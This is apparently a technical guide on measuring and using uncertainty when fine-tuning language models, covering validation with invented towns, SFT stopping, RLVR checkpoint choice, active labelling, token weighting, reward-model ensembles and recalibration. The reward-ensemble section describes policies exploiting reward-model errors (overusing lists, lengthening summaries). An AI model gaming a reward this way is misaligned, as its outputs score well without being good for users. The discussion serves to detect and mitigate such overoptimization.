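A team can combine most of the necessary tests by adding invented facts to its fine-tuning data. Suppose it makes up several hundred towns and asks what a resident drinks at breakfast. In a quarter of the towns everyone drinks tea, and in another quarter everyone drinks coffee. In the third quarter 70% drink tea, and in the last quarter 70% drink coffee. Each training example gives one resident's answer. The team then knows the true spread of answers in each town, and no town appears in the pretraining data.

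The rules also determine what an ideal learner should report. The table gives average values, in bits, for a learner that knows the four kinds of town but not which kind each town is.

| Examples per town | Epistemic, all towns | Aleatoric, all towns | Aleatoric, one-drink towns | Aleatoric, 70/30 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
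| Very many | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.88 |

Averaged over all towns, more data should lower only epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate for a single town can still rise or fall, because the data may show that the town is more or less varied than first estimated. The average aleatoric estimate stays at 0.44 because an ideal learner's current estimate already equals the average of its possible later estimates. A language model won't match these values exactly, but its estimates should move in the same directions.

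The validation then has five parts.

1. **Known spread.** Compare the aleatoric estimate with the true entropy in towns with many examples. Then check whether the epistemic estimate ranks towns by their actual error (the KL divergence from the true shares), separately for one-drink and 70/30 towns. Pooling them would mix real variety with missing knowledge. Real questions with many human answers should follow, since a model may handle artificial facts differently.
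2. **Unfamiliar questions.** Ask about towns left out of training, in the same wording. Epistemic uncertainty should be clearly higher than for well-covered towns. When Wimmer and colleagues showed image classifiers an unfamiliar kind of shape, an ensemble raised both estimates, while a Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic one. The choice of method can therefore decide the result.
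3. **Added data.** Train with 1, 4 and 16 examples per town, keeping the number of training steps the same. As a control, replace the extra examples with text on an unrelated subject, which should leave the epistemic estimate for the towns about where it was. In three of four tests by Wimmer and colleagues, the aleatoric estimate also fell as the training set grew. That may be correct for data in which nearly every image has one right label, as in the one-drink towns, so the test needs both kinds of town.
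4. **Repeated seeds.** Train at least two complete ensembles from different random starts, because the members of a single ensemble don't show how much its estimate varies. Use the same number of members each time. When disagreement is small, a five-member ensemble gives a mutual information about 20% lower, on average, than a very large one, because the members' own average lies closer to them than the true average does.
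5. **Every training stage.** Repeat the tests after SFT, preference training and RLVR, with the same questions, prompt format and temperature. As before, each ensemble member needs its own run through every stage.

The last part is most revealing if the later stages contain no information about the towns. The model then cannot learn from those stages what the residents drink, so any fall in the epistemic estimate for the towns must have another cause.

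| Change after a stage with no data about the towns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both estimates and the actual error stay the same | The stage has not disturbed the estimates for these questions |
| Mutual information falls, but the error doesn't | The members have become more alike without learning |
| Average member entropy falls in the 70/30 towns, and the error rises | The stage has removed real variety |
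| Mutual information and the error both rise | The members have forgotten facts or become confident in different answers |

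## Using uncertainty to choose data, checkpoints and stopping points

A team that has validated its uncertainty estimates can use them to decide when to stop training, which checkpoint to develop further and which data to collect. The right decision can differ even when the estimates are the same. For example, low entropy may suit a checkpoint that will be released directly to users but harm one that still needs reinforcement learning.

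### When to stop supervised fine-tuning

Accuracy, validation loss, ECE and ensemble disagreement can each point to a different stopping time. In Balabanov and Linander's CommonsenseQA run, for example, loss and ECE got worse after epoch 3 while accuracy barely changed.

Validation loss is the usual signal for when to stop training, but it can rise while the model is still learning. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions. At epoch 3, it gives every chosen answer a probability of 0.8 and gets 80% right. By epoch 6, it has learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. It gets 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half right, but it gives its chosen answers probabilities of 0.9999 on the easy half and 0.865 on the hard half. This overconfidence makes its validation loss higher than at epoch 3.

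| | Epoch 3 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 6, temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss (bits) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A team that stopped at the lowest raw loss would keep epoch 3, although epoch 6 is better after temperature scaling. To avoid this, the team can fit a temperature for each checkpoint on half of the validation questions and compute the rescaled loss on the other half. It can keep training while that loss falls and stop when it rises, because a rise means the model is getting worse in a way that temperature scaling can't correct.

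ECE is a poor stopping signal because it can be lowest before the model has learned anything. A model that guesses on yes/no questions and gives each guess a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

Ensemble disagreement is more useful for finding questions that lack training data than for choosing an epoch, because tracking it takes a lot of compute and it starts at zero for new adapters, whether or not they can answer the questions. The ensemble's loss can also be a poor guide for a team that plans to release one adapter, since a single adapter's loss rose much more than the ensemble's in the CommonsenseQA run. None of these signals replaces the check for forgetting described earlier, which uses questions that the base model answered reliably.

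### Choosing where to start reinforcement learning

Developers commonly start RLVR from the SFT checkpoint with the highest pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found a case in which that checkpoint was the worst one to start from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, and gave each one the same 400 steps of GRPO. They did the same with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with entropy in nats. Pass@10 is the highest average score that each checkpoint reached during GRPO.

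| SFT epochs | Qwen: entropy | Qwen: pass@1 before RLVR | Qwen: peak pass@10 | DeepSeek: entropy | DeepSeek: pass@1 before RLVR | DeepSeek: peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | – | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

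Longer SFT raised Qwen's pass@1 but lowered its performance after GRPO. DeepSeek also lost more than half of its entropy, yet its four checkpoints finished GRPO within three points of each other. In a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's checkpoints ranked in the same order by pass@10 before and after GRPO.

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts pass and others fail. If each of g attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group teaches the model nothing is

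(1 − p)^g + p^g

With eight attempts per group, more than half of the groups are useless when the pass rate p is below 8.3%. Qwen's deepest checkpoint started with a pass rate of 18.7%, which makes 19% of groups useless. By step 200 of one run, its pass rate had fallen to 2%, which makes 85% useless. DeepSeek's checkpoints started at 35% or more, which makes at most about 3% useless.

These calculations assume that every problem is equally hard, so they underestimate the share of useless groups. If the model never solves half of the problems and solves the other half 37.4% of the time, its average pass rate is still 18.7%, but 51% of groups are useless. A developer can instead sample eight attempts at each training problem before RLVR and count the groups with mixed results.

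The formula explains why a model with a low pass rate stops learning, but not why the pass rate fell. Low entropy makes attempts more alike, but similar attempts may all be right. Across the Qwen runs, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy before RLVR and −0.75 with pass@1, so pass@1 was the stronger predictor. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the answer, which may reflect how the model opens a reply more than how many solutions it can find.

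One proposed screen has two stages. The first flags a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. The second stops a GRPO run if entropy on a few test problems falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which saves 62.5% of that run's compute. On the seed used to illustrate the screen, the first stage flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the second-best average result. Neither stage flagged the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which had the second-worst.

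The size of the reversal is also uncertain. The peak scores of Qwen's 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints differ by 32.5 points, but in the evaluation with 128 attempts, pass@10 after GRPO was only 9 points higher for the 1.9-epoch checkpoint (64.3%) than for the 5.8-epoch one (55.3%). The 55.3% is also higher than the 48.1% reported as that checkpoint's peak, so the two evaluations must differ in some way. In the 128-attempt evaluation, GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five Qwen checkpoints, and the best score, 70.0%, came from the checkpoint trained for the most epochs, before any GRPO. A team that cared about pass@10 would have done best to skip this RLVR run.

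Label smoothing raises entropy artificially, but it cut the peak pass@10 of Qwen's deepest checkpoint from 52.7% to 21.4% in the one seed tested. Smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, and most of those tokens don't lead to another correct program.

A safer way to choose is to run short RLVR pilots from two or three SFT depths, including an early one. In the 128-attempt evaluation, both models did best when RLVR started after 1.9 epochs of SFT, though DeepSeek's lead over 5.8 epochs was only 0.9 points. Aphale and Liu cite a larger study by Kang and colleagues in which pass@64 and generalisation loss together predicted results after reinforcement learning much better than pass@1 did. Pass@64 would not have helped choose a depth for Qwen, since it was between 90% and 93% at every depth.

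### Choosing which examples to label

Labels are most valuable where they would change what the model predicts, which is what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure. Total entropy takes less compute because it needs only one model, but it can send the labelling budget to the wrong questions. Suppose two models give these probabilities to "yes":

| Question | Probabilities of "yes" | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
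|---|---|---|---|
| Has no single answer | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Has an answer the models could learn | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

Selection by entropy picks the first question, while selection by mutual information picks the second. One person labels the first question "yes", but another might have said "no", so the best prediction is still 50/50 after labeling. Under selection by entropy, similar questions therefore stay at the top of the list in the next round, and the team keeps paying for labels that don't improve the model's predictions.

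An *epinet* is a small network that estimates epistemic uncertainty without a full ensemble. It adds its output to that of the main model:

scores = main model(x) + epinet(features of x, z)

Here x is the question and z is a list of random numbers. Each draw of z gives slightly different scores, so ten draws serve as ten ensemble members. One part of the epinet is a fixed random network, which makes the draws differ at the start of training. A trainable part learns to cancel those differences where the data determine the answer. The main model runs once per question, and only the small epinet runs for every draw.

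In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) tested epinets on BERT, a model with about 100 million parameters, using the classification tasks in the GLUE benchmark. At each step, they took 40 unlabelled examples and requested labels for the four with the highest epistemic uncertainty. On average, this matched ordinary training on the full dataset with half as many labels. The results were almost the same whether they measured uncertainty by mutual information or by variance.

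With selection by entropy, performance improved quickly at first but levelled off, and on MNLI it never matched ordinary training. The MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and about a quarter of Steele's examples of this kind of judgement were contested. The same epinet did much worse with randomly chosen examples, so most of the benefit came from the selection. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, but took more computation.

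In an earlier experiment, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found no benefit from using uncertainty to choose training data. The models learned to predict which of two summaries people prefer. The method repeatedly picked the comparison it judged most informative out of 16, until it had 4,096 labels. Judging by the model's total uncertainty or by the disagreement of an ensemble worked no better than choosing at random. In another test, where the label probabilities were known, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the actual error.

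Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Osband and colleagues had some success with ensembles that also shared BERT's pretrained weights. Noisy labels may matter more. People often disagree about summaries, so a single vote on a close comparison is weak evidence, even if the model has a lot to learn.

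More recent work on preferences is more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that its method used fewer than 20,000 human choices to match a conventional RLHF run that used 200,000. The method combines an epistemic network with a small bonus added to every reward, and it updates the models as choices arrive, so the tenfold reduction isn't due to uncertainty alone. The measured uncertainty also depends on training settings. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the training loss penalizes moving away from the random starting weights, which keeps the draws different from one another. A stronger penalty would leave more apparent uncertainty after training on the same data.

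The team can check its selection method in two ways that cost little. It can spend part of the budget on randomly chosen examples, then compare the model trained on those with the same model trained on an equal number of selected examples. It can also ask a second person to label some of the selected examples. If the two labellers disagree far more often on these than on random examples, the method is probably choosing ambiguous questions.

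### Giving some tokens and examples more weight

When the labels already exist, uncertainty can determine how much each one influences training. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) trained models only on the 25% of tokens with the highest loss. They chose loss because it takes one pass to compute and correlated better than entropy did with epistemic uncertainty measured by dropout. This improved the models on the kind of task they were trained on but made them worse on other tasks. To prevent that, they also trained each model to match an ordinarily fine-tuned copy on the remaining tokens. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the combination improved Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B on both kinds of task.

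High loss doesn't always mean missing knowledge. Suppose a sentence continues with one word 90% of the time and another word 10% of the time, and the model already knows this. The common word has a loss of 0.15 bits and the rare one 3.32 bits. If only the rare word counts as high-loss, training on it alone will keep raising its probability until it drops out of the top quarter. Matching the copy on the common word's occurrences limits the damage. The best prediction under the combined objective gives the rare word

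0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

which is still nearly twice its true frequency. A wrong label has a high loss as well, so this kind of weighting also emphasises mistakes in the data.

*Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) weights whole examples instead. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how uncertain each training example was and used more label smoothing on examples with higher ratings, so an open-ended chat gets a looser target than a maths problem with one answer. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 3,000 examples of each kind. The model scored 65.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, compared with 55.1 after ordinary SFT, and its average maths accuracy was 44.5% compared with 42.7%.

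The idea is reasonable, because training on a question with many good answers shouldn't push the model towards only one of them. But label smoothing gives some probability to every token, including nonsensical ones, without identifying the other good answers. One sample answer in the paper, advice on coping with a breakup, contains "It's PalmarOS normal" and the non-word "feelements". A single sample proves little, but heavy smoothing would cause this kind of error. Several real answers to the same question would be a better target where a team has the resources to collect them.

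### Reward-model ensembles

RLHF eventually produces answers that get high scores from the reward model but are not good. An ensemble of reward models can identify some of them, because an answer that exploits one model's mistake may get a low score from another.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below uses a multiple of 0.5.

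| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bad, exploits four members | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |
| Bad, exploits all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second answer ranks above the good one under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. The third answer ranks first under all three.

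In early experiments, a much larger reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained the five small reward models on its choices, after deliberately reversing a quarter of them. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules showed no sign of exploiting errors and performed up to about 75% better than a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent exploitation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

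The five members differed only in the random start of their final layer and the order of their data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more variety helps. They pretrained five T5 models from different random starts and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. On a summarisation task, the summary that a single reward model chose from 64 candidates beat the SFT model's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

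Even those ensembles rewarded undesirable patterns. In one preference dataset, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members had learned from the same examples. In those examples, people slightly preferred longer summaries, for instance, but nothing showed when a summary was too long. Every member therefore gave higher rewards to even longer summaries, and disagreement stayed low where a warning would have been most useful.

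Two papers from 2026 clarify what an ensemble can do. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is a member's score. If β is very large, this gives the mean, and if it is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The catch is that five members give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. With β at 0.1 and a true variance of 0.1, the penalty should be 0.5 but could easily be 0.15 or 0.85. The argument is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty.

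Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce an ensemble's value. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. In their tests, four members were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any independent noise in that judge looks like an error that all the members share.

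They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If every member overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. That requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

In the most careful test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting answers by their average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, compared with 36.7% for perfect selection. Using all five judges instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points on average. None of the more complex ways to combine the scores clearly beat the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the size of the benefit may differ in other settings.

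Other methods go beyond ordinary reward ensembles. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each reward a range designed to contain the right value a set share of the time, and uses the range's width in GRPO. Such guarantees usually require new answers to resemble those used to set the ranges, but reinforcement learning makes the model's answers less like them.

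A reward ensemble addresses only errors in the predicted preferences, so it doesn't prevent the preference collapse described earlier. A team can look for errors shared by all the reward models by having people judge a sample of high-scoring answers. It can also track simple properties of the answers, such as length, lists and copied text, and investigate when they move far outside the range in the preference data.

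### Recalibrating a finished model

If training has made the probabilities too extreme, temperature scaling can correct them by dividing the raw scores by a fitted number, T. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

How well a single temperature works depends on the examples used to fit it. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE of four aligned models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature, T, either on the same kind of questions or on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The last column shows their method, CALM, also trained on Alpaca.

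| Model | No correction | T fitted on similar questions | T fitted on Alpaca | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked very well on familiar questions, but two of the four models did worse with a temperature from another dataset than with no correction.

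CALM learns a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary while it fine-tunes the model. It adjusts them to raise entropy on held-out text, and trains the weights to keep predicting the right answers. On Mistral-7B, a version with a single learned temperature had an ECE of 0.314, so the per-token parameters improved calibration. CALM reduced accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% on Mistral-7B and from 66.8% to 64.5% on the Llama model. When similar labelled questions were available, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models.

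Raising entropy is also a crude target, because it makes the model less confident whether or not it was overconfident. Jin and colleagues limited this risk by choosing the training settings with the lowest ECE, but calculating ECE requires labelled answers.

A single temperature cannot restore a lost ranking of right and wrong answers. In the earlier example of a model that gives 0.99 to every yes/no answer and gets 70% right, a temperature of 5.4 lowers every confidence to 0.7. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidences are still identical. Temperature scaling never changes the order of confidences when there are only two options, and although it can reorder some questions with more options, depending on how the remaining probability is spread, it adds no information about which answers are right.

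Temperature scaling can't restore the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty either. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 both to a fact it knows and to one side of an opinion question on which people split 70 to 30. A temperature of 5.4 lowers the opinion probability to about 0.70, as it should be, but also makes the model underconfident about the fact. When AUROC has fallen, alternatives to temperature scaling include a probe, an ensemble, a bounded DPO margin and DCPO.

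### Signals, false readings and cross-checks

| Decision | Signal | Likely false reading | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop SFT | Validation loss after refitting the temperature | Raw loss rises because probabilities are too extreme, although the model is still learning | Accuracy on questions the base model answered reliably |
| Where to start RLVR | Share of training problems with both passed and failed attempts | High pass@1, or entropy raised by noise, looks like readiness | Short RLVR runs from several SFT depths |
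| Which questions to label | Mutual information | High total entropy on questions with no single answer looks like missing knowledge | Second labels, and the same number of randomly chosen examples |
| Which tokens or examples to weight | Loss, or a stronger model's rating | Rare valid words and wrong labels look like gaps in knowledge | Answer frequencies in the data, and tests on other tasks |
| Whether to trust a high reward | Disagreement between reward models | Agreement on a shared error looks like certainty | Human judgements or an automatic checker, plus length and format |
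| Whether to recalibrate or retrain | ECE and AUROC together | A low ECE after rescaling hides a useless ranking | AUROC before and after training, and ECE on a different dataset |
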